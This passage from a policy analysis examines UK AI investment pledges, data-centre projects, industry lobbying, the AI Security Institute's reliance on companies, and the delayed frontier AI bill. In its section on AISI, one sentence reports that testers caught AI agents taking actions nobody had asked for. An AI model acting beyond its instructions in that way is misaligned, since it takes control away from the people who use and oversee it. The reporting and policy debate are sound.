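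Ministers promised more than 5,000 jobs in the zone. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2025) expected the Cambois data centre, on the Blyth site, to create 1,200 direct jobs in construction, which would end once the work was finished, and 400 in running it. It gave these figures in reply to a freedom of information request about another zone, in South Wales. For that zone, officials multiplied direct jobs by 1.5 to 1.6 to allow for work created elsewhere in the economy. The same method would give Cambois about 2,500 jobs. The 5,000 figure may still be reasonable, because the zone includes another site at Cobalt Park, near Newcastle.

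### Stargate UK

Cobalt Park was one of the planned locations for Stargate UK, a British version of OpenAI's global data-centre programme. Nscale, a British company that rents out computing power, would install Nvidia's chips, and OpenAI would use them to run its models. Because the chips would be in Britain, the project might appeal to customers who did not want their data to leave the country. Stargate UK was separate from OpenAI's July memorandum with DSIT, which included no promise to build anything.

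OpenAI planned to take up to 8,000 chips in early 2026 and possibly increase that to about 31,000 over time. Nvidia's wider plan was for 120,000 chips across Britain, of which Nscale would provide up to 60,000. At its largest, Stargate UK would have used only about a quarter of the chips in Nvidia's plan.

OpenAI paused Stargate UK on 9 April 2026. The company said it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). It also said it was still exploring the project.

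Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was cutting back its ambitious spending plans before a stock-market listing, which the company had not mentioned in its statement. Energy costs are a plausible reason to hesitate, because electricity is a large part of the cost of running a data centre. OpenAI's reference to regulation is harder to assess, because the company did not identify any rule that stood in the way. The project might have stalled even if Britain had changed its policies, because OpenAI also had its own reasons to save money.

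The Guardian then looked into how carefully the companies had planned it. OpenAI had apparently never visited Cobalt Park before the announcement (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*). AInauten reported that a response to a freedom of information request suggested neither OpenAI nor Nscale had ever met the local authorities. Nvidia appears to have visited in February 2026, five months after the announcement.

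This suggests that the plan was empty but does not prove it. Cobalt Park already had data centres, and a company that wants to put chips in an existing building may not need to meet the council. OpenAI would also have been Nscale's customer, so it might have left the site arrangements to Nscale. But Nscale had apparently not met the local authorities either, and ministers had made the project a centrepiece of the region's new zone.

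### Nscale's site at Loughton

Nscale's other large British project was in Loughton, Essex, where it planned to spend £2 billion on a data centre. Microsoft agreed to lease computing capacity there. The data centre's more than 23,000 Nvidia chips would form the country's largest AI supercomputer. Nscale expected the site to support 250 permanent jobs.

In an article about Stargate UK, Stan recalled an earlier Guardian investigation into what the newspaper called "phantom investments". The investigation had found that the site for a planned supercomputer was a scaffolding yard with no evidence of construction. The site was probably in Loughton, where the government had said the supercomputer would go.

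The larger problem was electricity. Nscale had expected a grid connection by the end of 2026, but learned that it would have to wait until the 2030s. In June 2026 Hardman was still promising that Microsoft's investment would deliver the supercomputer. By July, reporters had learned that the grid could not connect the site in time for its planned opening. Microsoft confirmed on 19 October that it had withdrawn, according to AFP's *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026).

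The Telegraph, which broke the story, did not give Microsoft's reason for withdrawing. The grid delay is the obvious explanation, and Microsoft's other dealings with Nscale support it. The two companies continued to work together in Norway, Portugal and the United States, under agreements worth $44 billion that run until 2033 (Ingham, 2026, *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*). Microsoft therefore seems to have given up only on the site. It is unclear whether it will spend the money meant for Loughton elsewhere in Britain.

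Nscale says it remains committed to Loughton and is looking for other sources of power. It will need to pay for them, and its finances are stretched. It lost $1 billion in the first half of 2026 on revenue of $140.6 million. *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale's UK data centre before IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Anthropic account for about 85% of Nscale's contracts and that its main Norwegian site was six months late. Nscale still has customers even if Loughton has lost its main one, as Anthropic agreed in August to spend $45 billion with the company over six years.

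Loughton is part of a wider problem with the grid. Between November 2024 and June 2025, the demand covered by developers' connection offers tripled from 41 to 125 gigawatts, and data centres accounted for at least 80 of these. Ofgem, the energy regulator, suspects that many of the projects are speculative and hold places in the queue that others could use. In July 2026 it proposed a fee of between £237,500 and £712,500 per megawatt, Ingham reported. The developer of a 100-megawatt data centre would have to put down about £24 million to £71 million, which it would get back once the site was connected but lose if it left the queue early. The fee would make it expensive to announce a data centre without a serious plan to build one.

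### The government's reply

Ministers responded to doubts about these unaudited pledges by telling Parliament that the Growth Zones' success was "not contingent on any single investor", in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Growth Zones*. They said the five zones together could bring in £28 billion from a range of developers. They also promised a dedicated unit for investors and support with energy prices, in addition to the zones' help with planning and electricity supply.

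The answer is reasonable about the zones. Blackstone's site near Blyth did not depend on OpenAI, and help with power would address the problems that OpenAI cited and that held up Loughton. But the £28 billion for all five zones is less than the £30 billion that ministers had advertised for the North East alone. The answer also does not deal with the main complaint, that the government publicised the companies' figures without checking whether the money would arrive. The government cannot force a company to keep a pledge, but it could publish what each one has spent.

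## Whether closeness to industry weakened UK regulation

The complaint that ministers took companies' investment figures on trust is part of a wider complaint that they became too close to the industry to regulate it. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, cites experts who warn that British leaders promoted investment and delayed regulation before working out what AI could do for the public.

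The charge that closeness to industry weakened UK regulation combines three claims. The first is that companies had access to government that other groups did not. The second is that AISI relies so heavily on companies' goodwill that the government hesitates to criticise or constrain them. The third is that ministers dropped or softened particular rules. Each claim needs its own evidence, because ministers can meet a company often and still regulate it.

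### Who got to see ministers

*Revealed*, from the investigative newsletter Democracy for Sale, reports 161 recorded meetings between the technology industry and the government from July to December 2024, Labour's first six months in office. Ministers held 90 of them with Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and 24 with two lobby groups, TechUK and the Startup Coalition. Senior officials at DSIT and the Cabinet Office held the other 47 with the same five companies.

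Only one of the five, Google, later made an agreement with DSIT, and the count ends before the first memorandum. It also leaves out charities, unions and academics, so it cannot show that companies got more than their share of ministers' time. Gina Neff, a professor of responsible AI at Queen Mary University, told the newsletter that many people in civil society found this government harder to talk to about technology than the last one.

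According to the documents behind the count, Peter Kyle met Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, on 24 July 2024, less than three weeks after Kyle took office. Hassabis agreed to act as a "sense check" on the government's work on "AI opportunities, legislation and safety". Governments routinely consult the companies that a law would cover, partly because those companies know what is technically possible. But Hassabis was to advise on legislation that would bind his own company. He later got a formal advisory role in the government's AI plan.

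*Zoned Out*, published by the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption in October 2026, compares how often ministers met companies and other groups about data centres between July 2024 and June 2026. Businesses and their trade associations accounted for 84% of the meetings it found with outside groups. Ministers met no environmental organisations and only two community groups, both after choosing the groups' areas for AI Growth Zones.

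DSIT told Novara Media, a left-wing news site, that it did engage with environmental groups, including through letters and conferences. Smoke (2026) tried to check this claim in *The Government Claims It Consulted Green Groups on Data Centres*. The department refused two freedom of information requests because a search would take too long. Smoke then asked 20 large environmental organisations, and none of the nine that replied had been consulted. He also notes that Spotlight's researchers used the published meeting records of 11 departments, which would not include letters or conferences.

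Companies would probably dominate such meetings under any government, since they build and pay for data centres. The absence of environmental groups is harder to justify, because data centres use a great deal of water and electricity. But the study covers where to put data centres and how to power them, and does not measure who influenced the rules for AI models.

Transparency International UK's *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026) reports a rise from 42 AI-related engagements in 2022 to almost 500 in 2025. The figures come from official records and cover UK ministers, Scottish ministers and members of the Scottish Parliament. Some of this growth was inevitable as AI became a bigger part of politics and the economy. The group also classified the 103 Scottish meetings since 2022 by content and found that lobbyists argued for more use of AI or more infrastructure for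 it in 63% of them and discussed AI's risks in 9%.

The UK government has more contact with lobbyists than official records show, though nobody knows how much more. Ministers do not have to report WhatsApp messages, emails or impromptu phone calls with lobbyists, and special advisers do not have to declare their contacts at all. Transparency International UK cites a Guardian report that Keir Starmer's business adviser held 16 undisclosed meetings with large American technology companies.

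Spotlight on Corruption found that AI companies also hired 38 ministers and senior civil servants over the same two years. A company that hires a former official can gain knowledge of how a department makes decisions, and officials still in post may go easy on a possible future employer, but the number of hires doesn't show whether either happened.

A related complaint concerns Peter Mandelson, Britain's former ambassador to Washington. Foxglove's *UK Government must disclose Mandelson’s role in UK-US tech deal* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that in February 2026 he still owned part of Global Counsel, a lobbying firm he set up. The firm had listed OpenAI and Palantir as clients in 2024, but the government mentioned neither in its checks before his appointment. This was a serious gap, though it is not evidence that Mandelson favoured either company.

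Ministers defend this contact. DSIT told Democracy for Sale that it would "always act in the public interest" and pointed to £44 billion of AI investment over the previous year. Baroness Jones, a minister in the Lords, called the claim that the government listened only to big technology companies "as unfair as it is unfounded". The records support only the narrower claim that ministers heard far more about data centres from companies than from the public.

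### What AISI's reliance on companies costs

AISI needs developers' consent to test their models, which gives it a reason not to embarrass them and gives ministers a reason to avoid laws that companies dislike. In its November 2026 report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that incidents will be disclosed, or that any action will follow when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety.

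AISI has nevertheless published findings that its partners may not have welcomed. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) mentions AISI's finding that two OpenAI tools had broken its hardest hacking test in five hours. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that AISI's testers have also caught AI agents taking actions nobody had asked for. A company might not mind evidence that its model is powerful, but it would struggle to advertise an agent that exceeds its instructions. AISI does not seem to have withheld unwelcome findings in return for access, although outsiders cannot know what it left out.

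AISI's access still proved fragile. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI. ITPro reported that this had never happened before with an Anthropic model. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that by 25 September the company had twice declined to submit a model within a month. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described fears in Britain that only Washington would review the most advanced models in future.

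Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. A US official said the aim was to secure American systems first, and justified the policy "because they're American companies". Narayan reportedly lobbied for AISI to keep its early access, and on 12 October he announced that it would. When Bloomberg asked whether that would last, he replied that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

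Anthropic's memorandum with DSIT did not prevent any of this, and a British law might not have either. Stan notes that earlier in 2026 the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, and Parliament cannot override an American order. In September, however, the White House made a request, which a legal duty to submit models in Britain would have given Anthropic a reason to refuse.

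MPs met a similar obstacle when they sought information about Anthropic's research. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, had examined how much AI was speeding up the company's work. It found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, asked for the unredacted report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, because the missing details could help competitors. She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

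Byrne (2026) replied by letter that day, saying the refusal reinforced concerns that companies put competition before public safety. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. His request shows that Parliament, at least, is willing to confront a company the government calls a partner.

The case for cooperation is that it gives the state knowledge it could not easily obtain by force. A law can require a company to hand over a model or a document, but it cannot as easily make engineers explain what they have noticed or help a tester who is stuck. Burnham based his November warnings about AI on conversations with AISI and the heads of AI companies. The business committee wants to protect voluntary cooperation and add legal powers, but ministers increasingly see the two as alternatives. Constantin cites a Guardian report that officials fear a new regulator could make AISI lose its early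 access to American models. If the report is right, an arrangement meant to help the state understand AI has become a reason not to regulate it.

### The competition regulator

The clearest sign that ministers were willing to weaken a regulator comes from competition policy. In September 2024 Kyle and the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, held a video meeting with executives from Amazon's cloud business. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which is independent of ministers, was then looking into Amazon's dominance of cloud computing and its investment in Anthropic. The executives asked the ministers for their views on the regulator. According to the documents that Democracy for Sale obtained, Kyle told them he was the "sector's champion" and promised to "advocate" for Amazon.

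Before the end of September, the CMA decided not to take the Anthropic case further. No document links that decision to Kyle's promise, and the larger investigation into cloud computing continued.

In January 2025 the government replaced the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with an interim chair, Doug Gurr, who used to run Amazon's British business. Ministers had reportedly pushed Bokkerink out to send a "pro-growth" message. They had a legitimate interest in how regulation affects growth, and a former executive can be a capable regulator. But removing the head of an independent body to send such a message puts pressure on its staff, who may expect similar treatment if they obstruct a large investor. The change came weeks before the first memorandum with a company, so those agreements cannot have caused it. It suggests that the government was already inclined to accommodate the industry.

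### The missing frontier AI bill

The frontier AI bill was the rule that mattered most to AI developers. Ministers had not introduced it by December 2026, and from late September they gave several different reasons for the delay.

At Labour's conference in autumn 2026, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain lacked the power and data centres to build superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than people, and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. Breese (2026) put the copyright claim to lawyers in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, and John Buyers of the law firm CMS said the minister was "overstating the position". Developers can train models on material they own or license, and those who use other people's work without permission usually risk a civil lawsuit rather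 than prosecution.

Narayan's argument would fail even if he were right about copyright. Labour had promised to regulate the companies that develop the most powerful models, but most of those companies train them abroad. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI but dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

About two weeks later Narayan was more open to new laws. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but said the government would not "look to law alone". He compared AISI to the factory inspectors of 1833, who enabled the state to enforce laws that had achieved little until then. The comparison also weakens his case, because AISI, unlike the inspectors, has no laws to enforce.

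Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that by early December the official position was that international agreement should come first. On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, went further, telling the BBC that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it regulated them alone. He also opposed a legal duty to have models independently tested before release. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law. Byrne disagreed, arguing that Parliament could still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

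Reynolds has a point about Britain's limited leverage, because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models. But there is little evidence that regulation would cut the country off from them. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which compared model releases with those in the United States. Companies delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK and 11% in the European Union, which has a law on AI. The higher EU rate is a drawback, but most models still reached Europe on time. The comparison is imperfect, because companies have more reason to accept rules in a market as large as the EU than in the UK.

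### Washington, copyright and parliamentary time

American pressure is at least as plausible a cause of the delay as company lobbying. The Centre for European Reform (2025), a think tank, judged that the UK appeared to have made concessions on technology rules to secure its trade deal with the US. Pinsent Masons' *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption* quotes lawyers who thought that the later Tech Prosperity Deal could also shape how British law evolves.

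Giardini (2025) found in *Is US Pressure Against Foreign Digital Policy Working?* that several governments had made formal commitments on digital policy in their tariff deals, and called these only the "visible tip of the iceberg".

However, Britain kept its Digital Services Tax and online safety rules even after Washington paused the technology deal. Both already existed, and dropping them would have been a public defeat. Ministers could abandon an unpublished bill with much less political damage.

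American pressure is difficult to separate from corporate pressure. The Trump administration treats large technology companies as national champions, as the Centre for European Reform notes, so their interests become American trade demands. Companies also lobby for trade terms that would limit future laws. Project DISCO, a website run by an American technology trade group, called for a UK–US digital trade agreement with a "do-no-harm approach" to regulation. Governments would have to consider the harm to innovation before proposing new rules for emerging technologies. Such an agreement could discourage a frontier AI bill even if it did not mention one.

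Copyright probably also made ministers less willing to introduce an AI bill. The government's plans for AI and copyright had already caused a dispute in Parliament, where one MP called them "the biggest copyright heist in history". A bill would have given opponents another chance to amend the law in favour of writers and musicians. This would explain why ministers avoided legislation in 2025, but none of the reasons Reynolds gave in December 2026 concerned copyright.

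A shortage of parliamentary time is a weaker explanation. It could account for a delay of some months, and the change of prime minister in July 2026 must have caused some disruption. But the government decides which bills get priority, and it did not choose this one, even though Parliament found time for the Data (Use and Access) Act in 2025 and for a cyber security bill in 2026.

No published document shows a company asking ministers to drop the bill and ministers agreeing. The better-supported explanation for the delay is that Britain relies on American models, which either their makers or the White House can withhold. That reliance would exist without the memoranda, but ministers still chose to respond to it by postponing the law.

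### Burnham and "tech boosterism"

Burnham talks about AI differently from Starmer, and had suggested he would drop Starmer's "tech boosterism". In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, which the Prime Minister's Office published on 30 November 2026, he warned of a "dangerous tipping point" as AI systems approached the ability to build themselves without human control.

He also gave the AI minister a seat in cabinet and set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs. The autumn Budget added £500 million for testing frontier models, AI-powered cyber defences and protecting public services. Narayan also cites two measures as proof that the government will act against companies' interests: a ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and a planned social media ban for under-16s. Both constrain technology companies, but neither covers the safety of frontier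 models.

On frontier AI, Burnham is relying on the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. He proposed that it agree a "Manchester Compact" under which developers would report incidents quickly and independent experts could check how they manage risks. Six days later, Reynolds rejected a domestic legal duty to have models independently tested before release. The two positions are compatible if the government believes only joint action will work. But a G20 agreement would need the support of the United States, which has been pressing other countries to loosen their digital rules.

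The government has made one significant move towards binding rules. In October 2026 it proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith, who opposes the amendment, says it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refuse. The bill could cover a developer if, for example, an energy company relied on its model. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a narrower purpose, which is to understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring.

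Even on the narrower reading, the amendment undermines Reynolds's argument that Britain cannot regulate these companies alone. It covers cyber security, not other dangers such as AI helping people make biological weapons, so it would not replace the frontier AI bill. The amendment's effect on companies will depend on secondary legislation, which the government plans to write after consulting the industry.
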